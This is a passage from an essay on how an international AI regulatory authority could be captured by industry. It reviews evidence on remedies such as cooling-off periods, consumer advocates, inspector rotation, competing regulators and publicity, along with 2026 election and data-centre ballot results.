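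*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won all nine of those races in an election that also gave them control of Congress. Republicans backed by the network that favours stricter AI rules lost as well. The industry's heavy losses show that AI money couldn't overcome a national swing, but they don't show that it had no influence.

Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. A Gallup poll had found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

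The industry was in an unusually weak position in these ballots. People who live near a proposed data centre know about it and expect it to harm them, and a ballot lets them decide without first persuading an official. The public would have no vote on an exemption from a worldwide ban and might never hear of it. The ballots are therefore good evidence that voters can defeat industry money in a direct vote, but little evidence of what would happen in a closed meeting of the authority's board.

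### Which remedies have worked?

Most remedies for capture have a short record, and nearly all of the evidence comes from national or local government. Each depends on conditions that a world authority might lack:

| Remedy | What it needs | Would the authority have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Other good jobs for former staff, and courts to enforce the ban | Doubtful, because frontier developers employ many of the experts |
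| Funded consumer advocates | A client with clear interests, and access to the files | Access only if the treaty grants it |
| Higher pay | Regular audits by outsiders | Only if members allow them |
| Rotation of inspectors | Plenty of qualified people | Probably not in the early years |
| Review of inaction | A court or reviewer above the regulator | Not in the illustrative design |

Cooling-off periods stop officials from taking industry jobs for a year or two after they leave. In 2011 Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states that had such limits for utility commissioners with states that did not. Commissioners in states with limits were less likely to move into the private sector, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. An AI researcher could fall badly behind in two years, so the authority might have to pay former examiners while they waited. The bans are also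 easy to avoid if they cover only registered lobbying. Igan and Lambert cite an estimate that unregistered lobbying in Washington is about as large as registered lobbying.

Many American states pay an official to argue for households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with these advocates allowed companies lower returns. Part of the difference may arise because states that care more about consumers are probably more likely to appoint an advocate. Daniel Schwarcz's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book suggests that advocates work best when they have a unified purpose, expertise and legitimacy. Nearly all electricity customers want lower bills, but the world's citizens disagree about what they want from AI, because some fear an accident and others hope it will help cure a disease.

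Higher pay has a mixed record against corruption, and seems to help only when officials have a real chance of losing it. When Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996, the prices they paid for basic supplies fell by 15 percent in nine months. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that purchasing officers' pay made no difference at the height of the crackdown, but that better-paid officers got lower prices later, when auditing was moderate. Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery, but Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that officers then demanded more money from truck drivers.

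Rotating officials has worked better. In a laboratory experiment by Klaus Abbink, bribes fell by almost half when the people playing officials kept changing partners. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers between borrowers. Officers reported more bad news when they expected a colleague to take over their files soon, presumably because the colleague would have found it anyway. An AI authority could rotate its inspectors in the same way, as long as it had enough of them and they weren't all friends with each other.

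A competing regulator is another check on capture. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency was visible only because a second set of examiners rated the same banks. The authority could set up two independent inspectorates, but Moss and Carpenter warn that dividing scarce expertise between regulators may leave each more dependent on industry.

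Of the safeguards against capture, reviewing inaction has the thinnest track record. Most checks on American agencies apply when they issue a rule, so an agency that helps an industry by doing nothing often escapes review. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office Sunstein once ran should also examine what agencies fail to do. Courts sometimes help, but slowly. In 2007 the Supreme Court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, more than seven years after campaigners petitioned for regulation. A secret training run could finish in months, so instead of relying on courts, the treaty could let a minority of the board, say ten of its 35 members, force the inspection of a suspicious data centre.

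Publicity may be as important as any formal remedy. In 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national news coverage of the pollution at Love Canal in New York State. American mine inspectors have also been tougher after well-publicised disasters. But reporters can't publicise an inspection that the authority keeps secret, and in many countries they aren't free to try. Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* cites an index that counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024.

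Governments can also restrict companies' access to an international body. More than 90 percent of these bodies gave private groups some form of access by about 2010, up from 56 percent in 1990. But as Daugirdas points out, the presence of such groups is easier to show than their impact, and states can change their minds about letting them in. At the World Health Organization, developing countries led the campaign for rules on dealing with companies, foundations and charities, after the Gates Foundation had become the organization's second-largest contributor. Similar rules could keep a developer's lobbyists away from the AI authority's staff, but the lobbyists could still approach the developer's own government.
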